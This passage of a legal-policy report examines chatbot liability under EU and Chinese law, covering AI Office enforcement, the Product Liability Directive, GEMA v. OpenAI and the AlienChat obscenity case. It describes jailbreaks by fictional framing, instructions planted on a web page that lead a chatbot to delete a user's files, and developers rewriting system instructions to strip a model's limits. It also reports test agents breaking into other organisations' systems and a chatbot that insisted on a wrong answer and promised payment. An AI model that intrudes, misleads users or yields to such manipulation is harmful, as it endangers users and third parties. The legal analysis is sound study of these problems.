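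The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, perhaps partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered a recall or fined anyone under these rules so far.

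None of this directly tests the argument that the user is to blame, because no user tricked the agents into breaking in. A better test would be a jailbreak that helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack in Europe. The AI Office could then ask for the company's report on the model, compare the predicted strength of the safeguards with what happened, and try the same jailbreak on competing models.

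Ordinary people can use a complaint tool to report AI systems that the office supervises. These include chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, so a parent in Lyon could use the tool to report ChatGPT. If a small firm has built a companion app on another company's model, a national authority is usually responsible. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point. So the smallest apps, which often have the weakest safeguards, may get the least attention.

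### Too strict or too weak?

According to TechInformed, Meta said that Europe was heading "down the wrong path" on AI, and xAI called the parts of the Code it didn't sign "overreach". Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Companies that don't sign the EU's Code of Practice face more questions, which puts pressure on them to sign. But Meta hasn't signed and still sells its products in Europe. The Act itself, which the EU's elected parliament passed, already requires adversarial testing and incident reports. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the Code for turning those general duties into concrete standards, which it expects to make the leading companies' practices safer.

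Companies might also block useful answers in order to pass the tests. Samwald and colleagues anticipated this and encourage precise methods, such as ones that reduce the risk of biological weapons without making a model much worse at medical research. They acknowledge that these methods take more effort than crude ones. But the Code doesn't penalise companies whose models refuse too much, so the incentive to be precise has to come from customers.

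Critics on the other side think companies have too much freedom. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, complained in July 2025 that regulators would receive essential information only after a model was on the market. The Code does require the report by the day of release, and the company shares its framework before that. But the model doesn't need the AI Office's approval, and with an interim report the full evidence can arrive three weeks after release. A jailbreak can appear sooner, as one did with Fable 5.

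Signatories also choose their own levels of acceptable risk, a weakness similar to that of California's SB 53. The Commission is in a stronger position than California because it can test the model and judge the result against Article 55, regardless of the company's framework. It is less certain that the Commission has enough staff to do this. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring more.

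Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in by OpenAI's models from a company blog post. He wants the office to use its powers more actively. Prompt incident reports would help, but a regulator that relies on companies to describe their own failures needs enough specialists to notice omissions. Victims who want compensation must rely on civil liability law rather than the Act.

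## Civil liability in Europe: the new Product Liability Directive and two German rulings

People injured by a chatbot in Europe can sue for compensation under national law, and a new directive makes some of these claims easier to win. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) replaces rules from 1985, and each member state must write it into its own law. Like the old rules, it makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products.

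The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if a company substantially changes its chatbot through an update, the law treats the result as a new product from the date of the update. Putting a new model behind an existing app could well count as such a change, so the big chatbots may come under the new rules one by one.

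### Software is a product, but information is not

The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, list AI systems as an example of software, and the directive treats their providers as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, would therefore be much weaker in Europe.

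The same recital adds that information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

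A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The injured person would reply that the newspaper's printing press had worked properly, whereas a chatbot has malfunctioned as software if it gives an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in *Garcia* when she tried to separate an app's defects from its ideas. The reply seems right for failed safeguards, because there would be little point in calling a chatbot a product if every answer counted only as information. It is less convincing when an otherwise sound chatbot gets one medical fact wrong. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which harmful answers count as product defects.

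### Which injuries count

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They can also claim for "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the recitals describe as damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. A teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot wouldn't qualify by itself, but depression diagnosed by a doctor could.

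Invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability under the directive on their own. If Grok altered a woman's photo to make her appear undressed, she would need a diagnosed injury to claim under the directive, however humiliating the picture was. Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, could not have used it to claim for damage to his reputation. Such victims have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

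### What makes a chatbot defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. This seems to cover a 16-year-old who tells a chatbot that he is writing a story.

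Two of OpenAI's arguments in *Raine* would be much weaker under the directive. A company can't make a defective product safe by adding warnings, and it can't use its terms of use to exclude liability to an injured person.

The directive is less helpful to claimants who want to compare companies, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. If one chatbot is much easier to jailbreak than another, the difference doesn't prove that the first is defective, though a court could treat it as evidence of what the public can expect.

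### Getting the evidence

Litigants in much of Europe have traditionally had far less access to the other side's evidence than those in the United States. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In a chatbot case, this might include safety tests, classifier scores and chat logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The company can request evidence too, such as the claimant's conversations with other chatbots.

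Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must help them in several situations.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
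| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The last rule could matter most for chatbots. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult, and a claimant can use the rule without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

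A breach of the AI Act might also lead a court to presume a defect, but only if the claimant can show that the breached rule was meant to prevent the damage in question. That would be hard to show for the Act's testing duties, which concern large-scale dangers.

### The maker's defences

A maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't do so if the defect comes from software it still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers stays under its control, so the company can't use this defence if an update weakens a safeguard months after launch.

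Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. A developer might use this defence after a completely new kind of jailbreak, but the industry already knows that jailbreaks exist. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar defence from a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded. It didn't matter that no test could find every cracked bottle, because the industry knew that bottles could have hidden cracks.

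If courts treat jailbreaks like cracks in bottles, a company can't rely on the defence just because perfect safeguards are impossible. It could still argue that the public expects a bottle never to explode but doesn't expect a chatbot to resist manipulation by an expert. Most disputes about jailbreaks will probably depend on whether a court accepts this argument.

A country may exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

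### If the user hurts someone else

Suppose a man in Cologne tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller, and the chatbot explains how to sabotage the brakes of his neighbour's car. He sabotages them, and she is injured in a crash. Her treatment, lost income and other losses from the injuries total €500,000.

She has to prove that the chatbot was defective. Her best evidence is that one sentence about a thriller got past its safeguards. The company could argue that this use wasn't foreseeable, because sabotaging brakes is a crime and a recital limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But that recital explains the presumption about obvious malfunctions, and even if she can't use the presumption, she could still prove the defect in another way. Under another recital, a maker stays liable when, for example, a third party exploits a weakness in the product's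 cybersecurity. So a user's crime doesn't always rule out a defect.

She must then prove causation. The company will say that the man could have found the same instructions in a repair manual. If she can't show that the chatbot's answer contributed to the crash, even with the help of the presumptions, she gets nothing from the company.

If she succeeds on both points, the company would owe her the full €500,000, even if a judge thought the man deserved 80% of the blame. Under Article 13, courts may not reduce a maker's liability because a third party's act also caused the damage. The company could then try to recover money from him under national law. In California, it would owe only its own share of her non-economic losses.

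The company therefore gains little by proving that the user behaved worse than it did. It has to show that the chatbot was as safe as people could expect or that the answer made no difference. If the man had needed a new attack that took an expert seven hours, the company would have a good argument that the chatbot was not defective, and without a defect it would owe her nothing under the directive.

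The same article protects a user when a stranger plants instructions on a web page that cause a chatbot to delete the user's private files. If the chatbot was defective, the stranger's fault doesn't reduce what the company owes the user.

### If the user is the one hurt

Now suppose a woman tells the chatbot that a character in her novel is fasting for 40 days. She follows the plan it writes, damages her kidneys and also loses €500,000. The company may pay less, because Article 13 lets courts reduce or eliminate its liability when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. If a judge put 80% of the blame on her, she might receive €100,000, and a stricter judge might give her nothing.

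The chatbot failed in the same way in both cases, so the company may save €400,000 or more only because the person who tricked it was also the one who got hurt. This can be defended as fair, since the woman chose to deceive the chatbot and follow the plan, while the neighbour had no say in either. But it gives companies less incentive to protect users from themselves than to protect strangers from users, although many lawsuits against chatbot companies concern users who died or became ill.

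The directive leaves the calculation of the reduction to national law. German courts weigh how much each side contributed to the damage. They hold a minor aged seven or over responsible only if the minor was mature enough to recognise that responsibility, and they don't blame people whose mental illness had deprived them of free will. A German court might therefore reduce a suicidal teenager's damages less than those of the woman with the fasting plan, or not reduce them at all.

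### When several companies are involved

If a tutoring app runs on another company's model and a defect in the model makes the app dangerous, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies then settle between themselves who bears the cost. When a maker is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable, so the injured person does not have to sue a company abroad.

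A business that substantially changes someone else's product and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act's test, this test doesn't depend on computing power, so a firm that removes a model's refusals could count as a manufacturer. If the firm sells a chatbot under its own name, it counts as the chatbot's manufacturer whether or not its changes were substantial.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody developed or supplied it as part of a business. This exempts a hobbyist who publishes such a model, but a company that gives one away may still be covered, because supplying something for free can be commercial. Anyone who builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial app is liable for the model's defects.

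### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to pass laws implementing the directive. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Nicolas (2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

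Other countries are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. In late summer, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, but Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. A Spanish victim might have to rely on Spain's existing rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the Spanish state for being late.

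The national laws should be nearly identical, since countries may not make them stricter or weaker except where the directive allows it. But Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the rule on excessively difficult proof, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### The directive that Europe dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The law would have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, and people suing a business for using an AI system carelessly rather than for making one.

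*Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) shows that the Commission was still revising the text in July 2024 to fit the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect lawmakers to agree. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, accused the Commission of leaving a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Fault-based claims over chatbots now depend on the national laws of the 27 EU countries.

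### GEMA v. OpenAI: who produced the lyrics?

The directive lets an injured person sue without first establishing who a chatbot's answer should be attributed to. Two German courts had to decide that question in 2025, one in a case about song lyrics and the other in a case about a false statement.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI replied that its models only reflect patterns in their training data. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it also argued that users are responsible for the output because they create it by writing the prompt.

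On November 11, 2025, the Munich court ruled for GEMA. The prompts had been simple, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German pop hit. OpenAI had selected the training data, trained and operated the models, and was responsible for their architecture and for the lyrics they had memorised. The court therefore concluded that the specific content came from the models. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* provides an English version of the press release in which the court explained this reasoning.

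The court didn't need to decide who is responsible when a user gets the forbidden output through complicated prompts. Because it gave the simplicity of the prompts as one reason for its ruling, OpenAI could argue in a later case that a complicated prompt shifts responsibility to the user. But the court's other reasons would still apply, since OpenAI trained the model regardless of what the user types.

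OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the chamber that had decided the OpenAI case ruled on a similar one against Suno, an American company whose AI system generates music. Like OpenAI, Suno attributed its system's output to users' prompts. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the court answered that Suno was responsible for every step before the output and therefore for the output. This judgment wasn't final either, and Suno was considering an appeal.

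GEMA worked harder to get its evidence against Suno. According to the blog p4sc4l, its prompts contained the title, the original lyrics and the musical style, but not the melody. The blog reports 176 documented prompts for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan" and four for "Mambo No. 5". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* still describes the prompts in the ruling as "relatively simple". If both accounts are right, a prompt can count as simple even if someone has to try many versions of it.

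### The Hamburg order against xAI

The other German case concerned Campact, a campaign group funded by donations. Grok posted on X that taxpayers' money helped fund the group. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading this claim and threatened it with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting Grok publish it from Grok's account on X, even though software had written the post. This approach is stricter than the one in *Walters*, where OpenAI won partly because of its warnings and the reader's own doubts. But the order carries less weight than a full judgment because it was a preliminary injunction, and a defendant can force a hearing by lodging an objection.

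It also fits a public reply on X better than a private chat. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT conversations from an account in its own name, so a court would need a different reason to hold it responsible for a falsehood that only one user saw. The Munich court's reasoning, which depends on who trained and operated the model, would be easier to extend to private chats.

### Did the New York Times hack ChatGPT?

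In the United States, OpenAI has made a stronger version of its argument about users. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and attached 100 examples of a model reproducing long passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI said that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT that way. The Times replied that it had simply entered the opening words or sentences of its own articles.

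In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether the newspaper had hacked anything. He found it plausible that users were infringing copyright through ChatGPT and that OpenAI had reason to know about it.

The news publishers then asked for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, partly to show that ordinary users received copied text without any hacking. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over in November 2025, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. This is a sensible way to test the claim, because the logs can show how often ChatGPT copies text when users aren't trying to make it do so.

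The number of attempts is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. If a simple prompt produces a copied article once in 20,000 attempts, one person would probably give up long before succeeding, but a million such attempts a month across all users would produce about 50 copies. It matters more whether ordinary users would write that kind of prompt at all.

### From lyrics to injuries

For physical harm, these cases are most useful for the courts' attention to how easily a user can get the output. If a user only has to ask for a chorus or tell a one-sentence story about a thriller, that suggests the company could have expected the result. Under the directive, an easy workaround would help to show a defect. The Munich court, however, used the simplicity of the prompts to decide who was responsible for the copying.

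Like the neighbour in Cologne, the songwriters and Campact hadn't written the prompts. So neither German ruling helps to decide how much compensation a user injured by an answer should lose for having asked for it.

Causation is much harder to prove in injury cases. A copyright or defamation claim can succeed as soon as the chatbot produces the words, so GEMA could produce its own evidence by typing prompts. An injured person has to prove that somebody acted on the answer and that the answer made a difference. Repeating the prompt may show that the safeguards are weak, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot.

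Arguing that a chatbot's answer is the company's own statement also carries a risk for the claimant. It defeats the claim that the user wrote the answer, but it makes the answer look more like the newspaper's advice about horseradish, which was information and not a product. It would be safer to argue that the software failed to block something it should have blocked. If a court still treats the answer as information, the injured person has to prove that the company was at fault, without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given.

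## China: treating the provider as the producer of what its chatbot says

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services give a chatbot's provider the responsibility of a content producer, whoever wrote the prompt. This rule settles in advance much of what the Munich court had to infer from OpenAI's control over its models when it held the company responsible for ChatGPT's song lyrics. Seven government departments issued the Measures on July 13, 2023, and they took effect that August (李, 2024, *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*).

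### What the 2023 Measures require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company counts as a provider whether it trained the model itself or connects to someone else's, so the company behind a small app can't avoid a provider's responsibilities by blaming the model's developer.

Chinese internet law has separate rules for people who produce content, platforms that carry it and users who read it. Article 9 of the Measures puts the chatbot company in the first group, so it is treated like the writer of an article rather than the website that hosts it. American companies argue roughly the opposite when they invoke Section 230.

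Article 14 also requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model (for instance by training it further) and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider discovers a user breaking the law with its service, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access. It must also keep records and report the user. This duty to report covers any illegal use of the service, while OpenAI's own policy on calling the police is roughly limited to imminent violence.

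So a jailbreak can get the user into trouble without getting the provider out of it. The company still has to fix the model.

The rule on accuracy is much less strict. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. Under the final Measures, providers must take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. This change matters when someone sues over a false answer.

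### Two thousand questions

Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't specify how safe a service must be to pass. China's cybersecurity standards committee supplied numerical criteria in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. That document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The 2024 document sets three tests of a model's answers.

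| Test | Minimum size of question set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can therefore answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, even though the Measures require providers to stop all illegal output. Unlike FAR.AI's estimates of the effort a jailbreak takes, the test's percentages also don't show whether an attacker would need a minute or a week.

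The questions that a model must refuse concern forbidden political content, violence, obscenity and discrimination. Harm to physical or mental health is a separate category, which only the general test of 2,000 questions has to cover. A model could therefore get a perfect score on refusals without being asked a single question like Adam Raine's.

The limit on refusals is a good idea that Western regulators have mostly left to the market. It also has a political side, because the harmless questions must include some on China's political system, history and heroes. A provider has to train its chatbot to answer these acceptably, because a chatbot that avoids the subjects altogether would fail the test.

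### The 2026 rules on companion services

China added rules for companion chatbots on April 10, 2026, when five government bodies jointly issued Order No. 21. The order took effect on July 15, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text. It applies to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to keep up an emotional interaction with the public. It does not cover chatbots that offer no continuing emotional interaction.

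Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties, including content restrictions, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and the elderly. American state laws on companion chatbots contain many provisions about children but almost none about the elderly.

In December 2025, the regulator published a draft that would have required providers to have a human take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Most American states ask for a referral to a hotline instead. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft with the New York and California laws. According to the paper, the American laws treat the chatbot as a neutral tool, let users decide what sort of relationship they want, and intervene only in extreme cases such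 as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and calls for building social values into the product. That contrast was fair for California's SB 243, but Adam's Law has since narrowed it with a two-hour daily limit for children.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps because of the July rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*. Some users grieved the loss. Critics of Connecticut's law fear a similar result there.

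### AlienChat: who produced the obscene chats?

The producer rule is administrative law, but a Shanghai court had to decide whether the makers of a chatbot had also "produced" its words under criminal law.

AlienChat was a companion app. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) refers to its two main developers and operators by the pseudonyms Wang and Li. The trial court found that they connected the app to a foreign language model in 2023 and wrote system instructions that bypassed the model's moral limits, so that it could keep producing obscene text. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) adds that they promoted the app with a chart of popular characters and rewards for their writers. Membership fees came to more than 3.63 million yuan, about half a million dollars.

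Police detained both men in April 2024, after a user reported the app. By then it had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid. Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of their 12,495 chats (29%) obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to 18 months. Both appealed. Their case depended partly on the technical question of whether the system instructions had caused the obscene answers. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, asked for expert witnesses and proposed an experiment, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 and in May heard from an expert it had chosen itself.

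It would have been worth sending the same user messages to the model with and without the developers' instructions and counting the obscene replies. If the numbers were similar, the instructions would have made little difference, and more of the blame would shift to the users or the model's original developer. The sample partly supports the defence, since 71% of the chats were not obscene and what users asked for must have mattered. But 94% of sampled customers had obscene chats, so the problem was not limited to a few determined rule-breakers.

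The authorities themselves could not agree on the offence. Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) traces how it changed in Wang's case.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of networks |
| Police hand over the case | Producing; illegal use of networks |
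| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

Producing material means making it, while disseminating it means passing it on, whoever made it. The prosecutors' charge was therefore compatible with the view that users and the model had written the chats and the developers had only delivered them. The trial court rejected that view because of the system instructions.

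On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating. The defendants' relatives and lawyer reported the ruling, but not the court's reasons. The change had little practical effect, because Chinese criminal law puts both acts in the same article with the same range of penalties. "Disseminating" is still an odd description of chats that only one customer ever saw.

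### The Yuyao judgment

In a similar case, a programmer named Zheng and five others jailbroke a model, again partly by rewriting its system instructions, and sold erotic chats and pictures through a foreign platform from January 2025. Their service made more than 370,000 still images but took in only about $24,000. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of them appealed, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

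The defendants argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, that the defendants had real control over the output, and that their conduct had directly caused it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that "technological neutrality" was no defense. She was more lenient about punishment, saying that courts should distinguish private chats from public distribution and give less weight to the enormous quantities a machine can produce at one click.

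In both cases, the company itself manipulated the model. Virginia makes a comparable allegation against Grok's makers, that weak safeguards were a selling point. Neither judgment shows what a Chinese criminal court would do if a user spent hours bypassing the safeguards of a chatbot whose provider had tried to prevent harmful output. The Yuyao court's reasoning depends on the defendants having removed the limits themselves, so such a provider should have a good defence to this charge, whatever its duties to the regulator.

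### A false answer in Hangzhou

Gowling WLG recounts a case in which a user asked a chatbot about applying to a college and got wrong information. When challenged, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

The court held that generative AI is a service and not a product, so strict liability for defective products doesn't apply, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The user therefore had to show that the provider was at fault and that the answer had caused harm. The chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, since a model can't make a contract on its provider's behalf. OpenAI wants California's courts to rule that ChatGPT is also a service, whereas the EU has legislated to treat such software as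 a product.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the provider had met its duty of care by using the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and by warning users about mistakes. The company had also completed its filing and safety assessment, according to a Workers' Daily commentary reprinted in Beijing Review (2026), so obeying the regulator helped it in a private lawsuit.

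The court declined to apply product liability partly because a provider has limited ability to foresee and control what its model generates. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 9, which holds the provider responsible as if it had written the output itself, but the two rules serve different purposes. The regulator aims to remove forbidden content and can order a company to correct its model without proving that anyone was careless. A person seeking compensation must prove both carelessness and a loss. If a chatbot writes an obscene story and misstates a college's entry requirements, its provider must deal with the story even if its safeguards were excellent, but it may owe nothing for the bad advice.

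Chinese courts have found some providers at fault. Courts in Hangzhou held an AI image platform liable for users' pictures that infringed copyright, and awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. The platform had argued that it was a neutral service whose users uploaded the material, according to Hogan Lovells. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that two companies had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for offering a tool that wrote fake personal recommendations for it. They had neglected their duty of care in how the tool worked and what it was for. The tool's purpose mattered in that ruling, as purpose did in the criminal cases, because companies that build a tool for faking reviews have little room to blame its users.

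### Speech, privacy and the official justification

The government says the companion rules are meant to promote "healthy development" while protecting national security, the public interest and individual rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions users' growing emotional dependence among the risks. Stanciuc reported that some users suspect another motive, that the government would like them to have children instead of AI companions.

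Dependence is a serious reason to regulate, and American legislators have acted on it too, but it doesn't explain China's political rules. The 2023 Measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. An answer can be illegal even if it hurts nobody. Because the categories are vague and the provider is responsible for everything its chatbot says, the safe course is to block whatever an official might dislike. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse or deflect questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example. Providers block such answers with the same filters and refusal training that keep a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, and they can't legally install the safety restrictions without the political ones.

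The duty to report users also puts them at risk. The Measures require providers to protect what users type, to collect no more personal information than they need, and not to hand it over unlawfully. But a company has to look for illegal use to discover it, and what counts as illegal includes political speech. Users generally register with a phone number tied to their real identity, so a report can lead the police straight to them. In North America the worry is mostly that harmless users will be reported by mistake, but in China the law may require a provider to report a user for asking the wrong political question.

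Even a case against a company can expose its users' private conversations. To convict the makers of AlienChat, the authorities went through 12,495 intimate chats by 150 paying users.
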